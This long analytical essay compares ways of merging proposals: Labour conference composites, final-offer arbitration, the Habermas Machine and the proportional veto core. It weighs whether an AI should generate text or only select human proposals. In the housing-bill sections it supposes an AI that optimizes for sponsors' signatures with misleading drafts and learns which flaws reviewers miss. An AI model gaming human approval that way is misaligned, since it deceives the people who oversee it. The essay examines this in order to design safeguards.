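Party officials can shape a composite without writing any of it, because they decide which motions belong to the same subject. A subject they split may win too few votes to reach the agenda. Workers' Liberty (2019), a socialist group active in the party, accused the arrangements committee of trying this with immigration. The Labour Party's *Conference Arrangements Committee Report 1 to Conference 2019* (2019) does list five local parties under "Immigration" and seven more under "Detention Centres", but immigration still won a place on the agenda.

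Workers' Liberty also reported that the 2019 climate meeting had agreed on a third text, from Leicester South, which called for an end to airport expansion and for public ownership of banking. The committee promised to put all three texts to a vote, then dropped the Leicester South one. In *Full report*, Michael Chessum (2019), an organizer of the Remain campaign, complains that when delegates arrived to merge the Brexit motions, they found Jon Trickett, a prominent opponent of a second referendum, sitting with Starmer at the top table.

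These accounts come from people who lost, and officials might explain the same events differently. But a member of the leadership team made a similar complaint in 2021. Andy McDonald, Labour's spokesperson on employment rights, resigned during the conference and wrote in his resignation letter, which The Independent quoted, that the leader's office had "instructed" him to argue in a meeting against a minimum wage of £15 an hour and sick pay at the living wage.

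Both policies survived the merging, and the conference passed them. Other policies did not survive. According to Workers' Liberty, text from the Fire Brigades Union and the Bakers' Union on public ownership of the banks was lost in the 2021 climate meeting. The composite calls only for new, publicly owned "green investment banks". A delegate could not have told from reading it that two unions had asked for much more.

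This loss was not necessarily an abuse, since the Fire Brigades Union promoted the resulting composite and may have given up the demand on the banks to get public ownership of energy. The rule permits such a trade but does not require anyone to record what the meeting left out or who agreed to it.

The leadership can get around the limit on words because Labour's governing body, the National Executive Committee, may put its own statements to the conference. In 2019 the committee proposed that Labour hold a referendum but decide which side to take at a special conference after the election. Neither composite contained that plan. LabourList's *NEC Brexit statement and the two Brexit motions going to conference* (2019) records that the statement passed. The limit still had some effect, because the leadership had to present its new idea openly as its own.

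### A committee that may rewrite

Doctors' representatives in England use almost the opposite rule. Local medical committees (LMCs), which represent general practitioners, send motions to an annual conference. Under the British Medical Association's *Conference of England LMC Representatives Standing Orders*, an agenda committee drafts a composite if it thinks no single motion covers a subject adequately. It may change the original wording and does not need the proposers' consent. The conference elects five of the committee's eight members; the other three are the chair and deputy chair of the conference and the chair of the general practitioners' committee for England.

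Most of the safeguards apply after drafting. A local committee can object to having its motion grouped with others, and the conference then decides whether to separate it. Any two members can propose an amendment in most debates. If a motion has numbered parts, the conference votes on each part separately unless a majority waives this. The proposers can also replace their motions with a composite they agree on themselves.

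This arrangement saves hundreds of people a night of negotiation and should produce clearer prose. But it relies on members to notice afterwards when a composite has dropped or changed something, and separate votes on the parts can break up provisions that depend on one another. Kent LMC's *Competence, Composite or Compost*, a guide to writing motions for the UK-wide conference, also mentions criticism that the agenda contains too many composites.

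### Vocabulary or consent

The presence of the proposers is a much stronger safeguard than Labour's limit on vocabulary, which excludes very little once there are many motions. If each of the 151 Brexit motions had 200 words, delegates had about 30,000 words to draw on, including most of the common words in English. Even if they had to keep whole sections intact, they could pick 30 sections out of 150 in about 3 × 10^31 ways, not counting different orders.

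The rule also does not preserve the meaning of the words. The housing composite in the Labour Party's *Conference Arrangements Committee Report 2 to Conference 2018* (2018) contains the word "end" and the phrase "council housing", so both must have appeared in the submitted motions. Read literally, the rule would have allowed the meeting to write "end council housing". The meeting did not need a rule against this, because no delegate who had come to ask for more council housing would have agreed to it.

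In 2018 the leadership's first draft and the text that replaced it both obeyed the rule against adding words. The first draft gave a referendum a few lines at the end, while the replacement came much closer to what many of the motions had asked for. The text changed because people objected to the first draft and stayed until midnight. In 2019 delegates refused a merger they could not accept, which let the conference vote on their disagreement.

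Consent has weaknesses too, because delegates may agree out of tiredness or may not want what their local parties want. Workers' Liberty claimed that a sizeable number of delegates at the 2018 meeting privately supported Brexit although their local parties had sent them with Remain motions. Refusing to agree also works only if officials let a rival text through, and Leicester South found that they might not. The Labour Party's *Standing Orders for Party Conference*, an earlier version of the rules, required the delegates present to agree on the final wording. The 2025 version refers instead to delegates "who agree the final wording", which seems to allow for some delegates not agreeing.

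### An AI in an empty room

Suppose an AI merges the ten housing bills under Labour's rule, with none of the sponsors present. Read strictly, the rule leaves the AI no text to use, because it bars the words of anyone who is absent. If the legislature drops that clause, the only remaining limit is that every word must come from the bills, and the AI could still write almost any housing law.

The limit would not stop the AI from pairing bill 2's automatic approvals with bill 6's staff cut, but bill 2's sponsor might if she were in the room. She has a good chance of noticing that the cut removes the staff her approval rule depends on.

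The legislature could therefore restore part of the safeguard by letting the AI draft the merged bill but requiring every sponsor whose text it uses to sign. However, the people who met in 2018 considered only three main drafts, while an AI could compare thousands and submit the one that the sponsors were most likely to sign. That draft might contain a fair compromise, or a sentence that each sponsor reads differently, like the one about keeping all options on the table. Scoring the AI only on signatures would not favour the compromise. The AI could also learn which flaws the sponsors tend to miss.

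A safer arrangement would leave the merging to the sponsors. If some of them write and sign a composite, it becomes an eleventh human bill, and the AI can choose it without generating anything. The limit on hidden harm rises only from ten to eleven times that of the average bill. If the sponsors cannot agree, the AI chooses one of the original ten bills, which avoids Labour's problem of passing two rival motions at once.

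## Final-offer arbitration: choosing a whole offer or choosing issue by issue

In many US states, the law forbids police officers and firefighters to strike. If their union and their employer fail to agree on a contract, an outsider called an arbitrator sets the terms, and both sides have to accept them.

*Dispute Resolution Procedures for Municipal Employees* (Bauer and Kava, 2003) describes three powers that a law may give an arbitrator. In conventional arbitration, she may write any settlement. In whole-package arbitration, each side submits a final offer covering every disputed issue, and she must choose one of the two without changing it. In issue-by-issue arbitration, she chooses between the final offers on each issue separately, so she can combine the union's offer on wages with the city's offer on pensions. These powers correspond to generation, selection and recombination, respectively.

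### Two contracts or thirty-two

Suppose a city and its firefighters disagree on five issues. The table gives the yearly cost of each side's final offer, in thousands of dollars, and the figure the arbitrator privately considers fair.

| Issue | Union's offer | City's offer | Arbitrator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 700 | 480 | 500 |
| Health insurance | 260 | 190 | 200 |
| Pensions | 150 | 50 | 140 |
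| Holidays | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Uniforms | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 1,220 | 780 | 918 |

A conventional arbitrator would award the last column. Under the whole-package rule, only two contracts are possible. If the arbitrator adds up the differences between each offer and her own view on the five issues, the total is 138 for the city and 302 for the union, so she chooses the city's package, even though its pension spending is little more than a third of what she thinks is fair.

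Under the issue-by-issue rule, two choices on each of five issues give 2^5, or 32, possible contracts, and the two sides proposed only two of them. (The ten housing bills can be combined in the same way, with far more possible results.) The arbitrator takes the city's figures for wages, health insurance and holidays and the union's for pensions and uniforms. This contract differs from her view by only 52, so with these offers she gets much closer by mixing than by choosing a whole offer.

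But the two sides would probably not make the same offers under both rules. Suppose the union cuts its wage demand from 700 to 530. Its package now misses by 132, less than the city's 138, so the union wins all five issues under the whole-package rule. Under the issue-by-issue rule, the same concession gains it nothing, because the city's wage figure is still closer to the arbitrator's. The union would have to go below 520 to win on wages, and it already wins on pensions and uniforms without conceding anything.

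### How far each side dares to go

Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to fix a problem with conventional arbitration. Negotiators who expect the arbitrator to split the difference have a reason to start from an extreme position and stay there. If the arbitrator must instead choose one side's offer, an extreme offer risks losing to a reasonable one.

*An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) works out the best offers when two issues are in dispute. In the model, the arbitrator picks the offer closer to what she thinks is fair. Neither side knows what that is, but both know that it follows a bell curve.

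The single-issue case, which Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill solved in 1983, shows how the sides balance greed against risk. Measure offers from the middle of the bell curve, and let σ be its standard deviation. The union asks for b and the city offers −b, so each wins half the time. If the union raises its demand by a small amount d, it gains d in the half of cases it wins, or d/2 on average. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by d/2. The arbitrator's view falls in that narrow strip with a probability of about (d/2) × 1/(σ√(2π)), and each such case costs the union the whole gap of 2b. The best demand is the one at which gain and loss are equal:

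d/2 = 2b × (d/2) × 1/(σ√(2π)), so b = σ√(2π)/2, or about 1.25σ.

Under the issue-by-issue rule, each side plays this game separately on every issue and asks for 1.25σ on each. Under the whole-package rule, with two unrelated issues that are equally hard to predict, Powers's formula gives only 0.89σ on each. The arbitrator's views may be high on one issue and low on the other, which partly cancels out and makes the total easier to predict than its parts. An excessive demand is therefore more likely to lose, and the loss covers both issues. With five such issues, the same calculation gives 0.56σ on each, less than half the issue-by-issue demand.

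The advantage shrinks as the issues become more closely related. If an arbitrator who is generous on wages is always equally generous on pensions, nothing cancels out, and the package demand is 1.25σ again.

Stevens warned against whole packages because an arbitrator might have to choose between two extreme and unworkable ones. Powers disagrees, arguing that each side does best by keeping all its offers reasonable. But Powers's formula partly supports the warning. Under whole-package arbitration, it has each side move equally far from the center on both issues, even if one is much harder to predict. Suppose the arbitrator's view on wages has three times the spread of her view on uniforms, and the two are almost unrelated. Measured in standard deviations of the uniform issue, the package demand is about 2 on each issue, which is milder than the issue-by-issue demand on wages (3.76) but more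 extreme than the one on uniforms (1.25).

Powers also argues that whole-package awards vary more, which should give the sides more reason to settle first. In the model this extra risk is small. With two equally unpredictable issues and a correlation of 0.5, the total award's standard deviation is only about 6 percent higher than under the issue-by-issue rule, and with no correlation the standard deviations are equal.

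The model assumes that both sides value every issue in money and at the same rate. Real negotiators may care about different things, and a package then lets a union concede on schedules that matter more to the city in return for its wage demand. An arbitrator who decides each issue separately can accept the concession and reject the demand, so the union has less reason to offer the trade.

The model also leaves out interactions between issues. Suppose the city proposes crews of three with new engines designed for three, and the union proposes crews of four with the old engines. An arbitrator who decides the two issues separately could award crews of three with the old engines, which neither side considers safe. *Final-Offer-Selection VS Last-Offer-by-Issue. Systems of Arbitration* (Subbarao, 1978) calls such a result an "uncoordinated package" and notes that a side may like it less than its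 opponent's entire offer. Subbarao also recognized that fear of such an award might make the sides concede more, so theory alone cannot show which rule brings them closer together.

### Laboratory tests

Subbarao tested the two rules on 44 students from collective bargaining classes at the University of Minnesota. They formed 22 pairs, 11 under each rule, with one student playing a firefighters' union and the other a city. Each pair bargained over a pay rise and weekly hours, both on a scale from 1 to 10, by exchanging written bids for up to 30 minutes. Their points counted toward their course grades.

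Adding the two issues together, the two sides' final bids were on average 2.8 points apart under the whole-package rule and 5.9 under the issue-by-issue rule. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (t = 3.4). The unions conceded about the same amount under both rules, 4.4 and 4.3 points. The employers conceded 4.7 points under the whole-package rule and 3.3 under the issue-by-issue rule, but that difference was not statistically significant.

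The issue-by-issue pairs had started about 1.6 points farther apart, calculated by adding their concessions back to the final gaps, and this accounts for half of the difference at the end. The rule may have affected the first bids too, since the students knew it before they made them. But the students had chosen the more convenient of two sessions, one for each rule, so the two groups may have differed from the beginning. The "arbitrator" also decided at random, by tossing a coin or using a table of random numbers, without the students knowing. The experiment therefore could not test whether people learn over time that moderate offers win.

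Other experiments comparing final-offer with conventional arbitration have produced conflicting results. Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) held uncertainty about the arbitrator's view constant and found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration. Dickinson, in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, found the fewest disputes under conventional arbitration. Kritikos found the opposite in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*. In his experiment, about 10 percent of negotiations failed with no arbitrator and a third failed with a conventional one, while final-offer arbitration raised the failure rate only slightly. Limiting an arbitrator to the parties' offers therefore does not reliably produce more agreements, even if it produces milder offers.

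### Wisconsin and Michigan

Wisconsin adopted binding arbitration for most police officers and firefighters in 1971 and for other municipal workers in 1977. By 2003 it used the whole-package rule for nearly all of them, and it had never authorized the issue-by-issue rule. It also gave both sides a chance to moderate their offers before the arbitrator saw them. A state commission collected the final offers and had to keep its investigation open until each side knew the other's offer and no longer wanted to change its own. After that, neither side could change its offer without the other's consent.

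Bauer and Kava report that Wisconsin had 74 certified arbitrators, each with three or four cases a year, which suggests 220 to 300 cases a year. This does not give a settlement rate without the number of contracts negotiated.

Michigan began with conventional arbitration for police officers and firefighters under Act 312 of 1969. Critics said it led to high awards and drove the sides apart. In 1972 some legislators wanted to keep conventional arbitration, while others wanted to limit arbitrators to the sides' final offers on all issues. They compromised on final offers for each economic issue and conventional arbitration for the rest. The current law, the Michigan Legislature's *Compulsory Arbitration of Labor Disputes in Police and Fire Departments* (1969), still requires the panel to adopt one side's last offer on each economic issue.

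The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Compulsory Arbitration in Michigan* (1986) counted who won these issues in 105 awards.

| Year | Awards | Economic issues | Won by employers | Won by unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 22 | 114 | 70 (61%) | 44 (39%) |
| 1983 | 37 | 207 | 115 (56%) | 92 (44%) |
| 1984 | 46 | 194 | 109 (56%) | 85 (44%) |

The average award settled about five economic issues, so a typical panel could choose among around 32 possible contracts. Over the three years, employers won 57 percent of these issues, including 55 percent of wage issues and 66 percent of retirement issues. Unions won 63 percent of the non-economic issues, on which the panel could also write its own terms.

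An even split like this could result from arbitrators giving each side some wins to keep both content, but it could also result from deciding each issue independently. If a panel decided five issues that way, with a 57 percent chance of the employer winning each one, one side would win all five only about 7 percent of the time. Nearly every award would therefore look balanced without anyone trying to balance it. The count also gives a uniform allowance the same weight as a pay rise.

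Michigan's issue-by-issue rule did not stop the parties from bargaining. Arbitration settled only 7 to 14 percent of police and fire contracts a year from 1980 to 1984, and about two-thirds of requests for it ended in a voluntary settlement. Ellman (1978), in *Decision-making in public-sector interest arbitration*, judged that the process had satisfied most of the parties most of the time.

Issue-by-issue selection may have encouraged the two sides to leave more issues for the panel. In 1983 Detroit and its police union took more than a hundred issues to arbitration. If all of them had been economic, the panel would have had over 10^30 possible contracts to choose from. The Citizens Research Council suggested that a whole-package rule would limit such lists, because each extra demand could put the rest of a side's offer at risk. The main objection, which the council also gave, is that an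 inexperienced side could lose its whole package over one item it did not know was unreasonable.

Creech (1990), in *Compulsory Interest Arbitration for Public Safety Personnel*, adds a political reason for long lists of demands. Negotiators answer to groups within their own side, each with a favorite demand, and it is easier to tell a group that the arbitrator will decide than that its demand has no merit.

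### New Jersey's mixed rule

New Jersey combined the two forms of final-offer arbitration for its police officers and firefighters. Under a 1977 law, if the two sides could not agree on another method, each had to submit its economic demands as a single package, while the arbitrator decided the other issues one by one. In *Interest Arbitration*, Buchheit (1990), an arbitrator who worked in both New Jersey and Pennsylvania, compares the two states. In Pennsylvania, which used conventional arbitration, the sides often took unreasonable positions and seldom settled at the hearing. In New Jersey they usually dropped such positions for fear of losing, and many settled.

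The two states differed in more than the rule. New Jersey's arbitrators mediated throughout the hearing and told the sides when a demand was unreasonable, and a state agency gave the arbitrators data on other settlements. Pennsylvania had no such agency, and its hearings involved little mediation. Any of these differences could have produced the extra settlements.

Even counting settlements is difficult. Buchheit cites Richard Lester's guess that half to two-thirds of New Jersey's conventional awards in 1987 were agreements that the sides had asked the arbitrator to issue in his own name. For final-offer awards, Lester guessed between an eighth and a fifth. If he was right, official counts exaggerate how often the sides failed to settle, and do so much more for conventional arbitration than for final-offer arbitration. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* also warns that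 procedures with the same label may follow different rules. Wisconsin alone had several procedures. Milwaukee's police had conventional arbitration, and from 1993 a school district could avoid arbitration on teachers' pay by making an offer that met a formula in the law.

Comparisons within one state avoid some of these problems. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2025) studies wage disputes in New Jersey. Its online appendix reports on 579 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995, in which the more aggressive a side's offer was, the less likely it was to win. This penalty is supposed to keep offers moderate. It also means that a side can win more often just by asking for less, so Michigan's count of victories does not show who got the better contracts.

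In a 2021 draft, Kong, Tang and Silveira used a model fitted to the New Jersey data to simulate both systems. Final-offer arbitration brought the offers closer together and gave the arbitrator more information about the case, but it also made the awards more variable. The published paper concludes that conventional arbitration performs better overall, because the arbitrator's freedom to choose any award outweighs the loss of information. A rule that improves the proposals can thus produce worse decisions. But this result depends on the arbitrator having trustworthy judgment, which is in doubt with a powerful AI.

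### What sponsors would put in their bills

The sponsors of the ten housing bills would write them differently if the AI's powers changed. Suppose one sponsor wants to add a tax break for a local builder. If the AI has to choose a whole bill, the tax break could make her lose all twenty provisions. If the AI may take provisions separately, it can refuse the tax break and keep the rest, so she risks very little by including it. The other nine sponsors can reason the same way. Competition limits the damage, since an extreme provision has nine rivals instead of one, but the sponsors still have less reason to leave it out.

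If permission to mix leads sponsors to pad their bills, the tenfold limit on hidden harm becomes weaker, even when harms simply add up and no provisions interact. For example, if padding raises the average bill's harm from 100 units to 150, the limit rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

Letting the AI add its own compromise could have a similar effect. Iowa let arbitrators choose a neutral fact-finder's recommendation instead of either side's offer. Creech warned that if arbitrators kept choosing the recommendation, the sides would have less reason to moderate their offers.

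However, choosing among whole bills improves only what the chooser can see. A union moderates its offer toward its best guess at the arbitrator's view, and sponsors would similarly revise their bills to raise the AI's score. If the score leaves out floods, a sponsor can make her bill more competitive by cutting flood protection to save money, and she has the strongest reason to do so when the whole bill is accepted or rejected on its score. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2003) found that over 18 years of final-offer arbitration in New Jersey, nearly all parties came to hire outside experts, mainly to influence the decision. Sponsors could use their own AI systems to test thousands of drafts in a day if they knew how the AI scored bills.

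The quantilizer's guarantee assumes a fixed base distribution, but here the proposals depend partly on how sponsors expect the AI to choose among them. A legislature could collect the bills before announcing what the AI may do with them, but after the first round sponsors would know the rules.

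## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes a group's statement

Google DeepMind has built an AI system that roughly reverses final-offer arbitration, in which the two sides write the proposals and an outsider chooses one. People write down their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI then writes statements on behalf of the whole group, and the people vote on these statements, which have no legal force.

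Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system and its tests on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine uses two language models. The larger one writes statements, and its developers trained it on earlier statements that participants had rated highly. The smaller one predicts how each person would rank a set of statements, and the developers trained it on participants' actual rankings.

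A typical group has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question.

| Step | Who writes | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words | People | |
| 2. The writing model drafts 16 candidate statements | AI | |
| 3. The other model predicts each person's ranking of the 16, and a voting rule keeps one | | AI |
| 4. The AI repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four statements | AI | AI |
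| 5. People rank the four, and the same voting rule picks a winner | | People |
| 6. Each person privately criticizes the winner | People | |
| 7. The AI drafts and filters revised statements, and people rank them | AI | AI, then people |
| 8. People choose between the first winner and the revised one | | People |

The AI writes 64 candidate statements in four runs of 16, and people see only four of them. It discards the other 60 through simulated elections, based on its guesses about how people would vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed.

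### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze rule, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose seven people rank three statements:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
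| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. Under the Schulze rule, a chain of victories is only as strong as its weakest win. B has a chain to A through C, but its weakest win has four votes, while A beats B directly with five. A also has a chain to C through B with five votes at each step, while C beats A with only four, so A wins.

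The developers wanted a voting rule that would keep near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is a real danger when one model writes all of them. Suppose three people out of five want a rent cap, and the AI writes three versions of a statement for the cap and one against it. If only first choices counted, each version might get one vote, and the statement against the cap would win with two. Under the Schulze rule, every version beats that statement by three to two, so one of them wins. *habermas machine*, an explainer on LessWrong, gives resistance to tactical voting as a second reason for choosing the rule.

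### Tests with human mediators and a citizens' assembly

To compare the AI with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the AI and preferred the AI's 56 percent of the time.

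This is a modest lead over amateur mediators, in a comparison with no round of critiques. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and people tended to favor longer ones. But participants agreed more with the AI's statements even after the researchers corrected for length. A separate panel of 155 raters judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no difference in whether the statements summarized opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

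Critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the winning statement revised after their critiques to the initial winner 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into critiquing, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions that used those critiques alongside revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

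Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. In the same three experiments, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of these, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

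In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. This suggests that the group statement brought people together, and that it may not have had to come from an AI.

For a more realistic test, the researchers held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement rose as it had in the other experiments. On five of the nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easing asylum seekers' entry to the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but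 views on Brexit did not change.

When separate groups all shift the same way, the AI may have influenced them. The researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned toward one side moved further toward that side, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). But the estimate was positive, so the test cannot rule out a small effect.

They also estimated how much each side's opinions counted in the statements. Software converted every text into a list of 768 numbers and used these to place it on a line between "no" and "yes". In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 after the critiques. The weight probably rose because the first statement suited the majority better, so the minority's criticisms moved the revision toward its own side.

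Majorities grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and minorities in only 20 to 26 percent, even though the minority had extra weight in the text.

### Is synthesis a kind of selection?

Someone who wanted to limit an AI to choosing among human proposals might still accept the Habermas Machine, because it works from opinions that people wrote and people take the final vote. On a scale from "no" to "yes", 96 percent of its statements fell within the range of the group's opinions. They could argue that the AI only words a position the group already holds.

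On the other hand, a person who votes in step 5 chooses among four options written by the AI, not by members of the group. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the Habermas Machine applies its fairness rule only after a model has written the options. The model decides which parts of people's opinions to emphasize and which trade-offs to make, and a fair vote cannot select an option that the model never wrote.

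The AI can do more than find words for existing positions; it can also add ideas that nobody in the group suggested. In an example from the supplement to the 2024 paper, which *habermas machine* recounts, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement they ranked first mainly opposed compulsion. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the five had suggested. The revised versions changed only minor details.

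The 96 percent figure is consistent with this example because the measure has only one dimension. Spending money to raise turnout falls between forcing people to vote and leaving turnout alone, so a statement proposing it could be well within the group's range even though the proposal is new. The measure shows that the AI rarely takes a more extreme position than the group does, but it can't show whether the AI has added a policy.

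The Habermas Machine therefore writes policy. People choose afterward, but only among statements the AI wrote. They also have less control than a legislature, because the procedure always produces a winner. A participant who dislikes all four statements can give them low ratings but cannot vote to reject them all.

The developers accept that an AI may add new content. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that common ground often involves "novel syntheses", and they suggest that an AI might put forward plans of action that no participant had raised. They intend its statements as proposals that people may criticize, revise, approve or reject, not as binding policy. Their safeguard is human approval of the result, whereas restricting the AI to human proposals limits what people are asked to approve.

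They also acknowledge that nothing in the 2024 system made the drafts reflect the range of views in the group, so voters could feel badly represented by the options even when the count was fair. The system only prevented the writing model from offering exactly the same draft twice. Palomo Hernández (2025) objects more broadly, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the design "relegates humans to a secondary role". This is too strong for the 2024 experiments, where people's critiques measurably changed the text, but it describes steps 2 to 4 well.

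The quantilizer's reasoning helps show how much protection those steps give against harmful statements. Suppose the writing model produces a harmful statement once in 10,000 drafts. With 64 drafts, the chance that any of the four statements people see is harmful is at most 64 in 10,000, however badly the predicting model chooses. This limit is fairly tight, but it depends on how often a language model writes something harmful, whereas the quantilizer's limit in the housing example depends on how often people do. It therefore gives no protection against a harm that is rare in human proposals but common in the model's drafts.

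People would have an even smaller part in the writing if the system were scaled up. For a town of 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people each. The AI would write a statement for each table, merge the statements of ten tables at a time, and then merge those ten results into one. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single merger of 1,000 opinions. But from the second level on, the AI would be combining its own statements, and a policy it added at one table could reach the final text even though no person had proposed it.

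### A majority that prefers an insult

The final vote also has a weakness, because the Schulze rule follows even a very small majority, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The minority's weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee the minority in any particular group any influence.

They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and insults a minority the other time. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 of its drafts, 99 neutral and one insulting. The voters see no difference among the neutral drafts, but 51 slightly prefer the insult and 49 hate it. The insult beats every neutral draft by 51 votes to 49, so it wins. The protection against vote-splitting makes this worse, because the rule treats the 99 neutral drafts as one, so it makes no difference that the model almost never writes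 the insult.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi and her or his coauthors would give minorities a veto in proportion to their size.

 They use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group that makes up a share t of the voters can block a statement if there is a set of other statements such that:

- every member of the group prefers every statement in the set to the one they want to block, and
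- the set makes up more than 1 − t of all the statements.

The core consists of the statements that no group can block. For example, a group with 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 70 percent of the statements. A larger group has to agree on fewer alternatives.

The 49 opponents of the insult can block it if they all prefer more than 51 percent of the statements to it. They prefer all 99 neutral ones, so they can block it. Even two opponents out of 100 could do so, because they would need more than 98 percent of the statements and they prefer 99 percent. The 51 people who like the insult cannot block the neutral statements, because they would need more than 49 percent of the statements and they prefer only one in 100.

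A language model can write far more statements than anyone could check. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a set of statements by the probability that the model would write one of them, and they allow a small tolerance, ε. To block a statement, a group now needs a set with a probability above 1 − t + ε. Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements no group can block always have a total probability of at least ε.

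We can use this to calculate how many drafts the AI needs. Each draft has a chance of at least ε of being in the core, so the chance that none of m drafts is in the core is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1, the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts include a statement in the core at least 81 percent of the time, and 30 drafts do so more than 95 percent of the time.

That statement is much harder to recognize than to write. Chooi and colleagues propose a method that draws a large number of statements, picks a voter at random, and deletes the one this voter likes least. It repeats the deletion with further random voters until one statement is left.

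Suppose nine voters each delete one of ten statements, leaving one survivor. Suppose also that three of the voters prefer every statement in some set to the survivor. None of the three deleted anything from that set, because the survivor was still available and they liked it less. The set therefore excludes the survivor and the three statements they deleted, so it has at most six of the ten. Three voters out of nine would need a set of more than two-thirds of the statements to block the survivor, so they cannot.

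The result holds for a whole population and everything the model might write only if the sample is large. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 11,000 statements and almost as many questions to voters. Halving ε roughly quadruples both numbers, and no other method can avoid this growth. Neither number depends on the size of the population. But nobody will read thousands of statements to find the worst one, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, as it does in the Habermas Machine.

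Much smaller samples did well in simulations. On six political topics, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. Each voting method was given only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers scored its choice by the smallest tolerance at which nobody could block it, so lower is better. A veto method averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic, and the Schulze rule averaged between 0.003 and 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first-choice votes scored 0.087 on abortion, worse than picking at random (0.061).

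The Schulze rule's scores are several times higher than the veto method's on most topics, but they are still low. The rule permits failures like the insult, but these results do not suggest that they are common. The comparison also favors the veto method, because the score measures exactly what that method is designed to achieve.

In the same experiments, a language model wrote a new statement after seeing the 20 statements and the voters' rankings. It did reasonably well, scoring between 0.003 and 0.010 (lower is better), but the veto method did better on every topic by choosing one of the 20. When all the voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, a model that saw only the 20 statements scored 0.23, worse than a random choice (0.18), while the veto method scored 0.001. Simulated voters are a weak substitute for real ones, but the result supports a practical argument for selection.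 A model may misjudge a group that differs from the public it was trained to satisfy, and choosing among the group's own statements depends less on the model's judgment.

### Who decides what is normal

The proportional veto core protects a minority only if the statements are a fair sample. If the model wrote the insult 60 percent of the time, the 49 opponents would prefer only 40 percent of the statements and could no longer block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters have to find the distribution of statements broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model not yet trained to behave as an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate, or one trained specially for the purpose. Another option, which they used in their simulations, is to pick a voter at random and have the model write from that person's point of view.

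The quantilizer depends on its base distribution in the same way. With the ten housing bills, the obvious choice is to count each bill equally. Suppose 40 percent of legislators prefer the other nine bills to bill 1. To block bill 1, they must prefer more than 60 percent of the bills to it, and they prefer 90 percent. But if the sponsors of bill 1 submit 20 near-copies, there are 30 bills, and the opponents prefer only nine of them, or 30 percent, so they can no longer block it. The Schulze rule resists this tactic if voters treat the copies alike, so a legislature that replaced it with the proportional veto core would need another way to stop sponsors from submitting near-copies.

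### Agreement as the wrong target

Some people think the AI should not be looking for agreement at all, and a better voting rule does not answer them. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusion and people's autonomy. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarizes the central objection, which is that Habermas treated a kind of consensus as a condition people need before they can deliberate properly and did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus.

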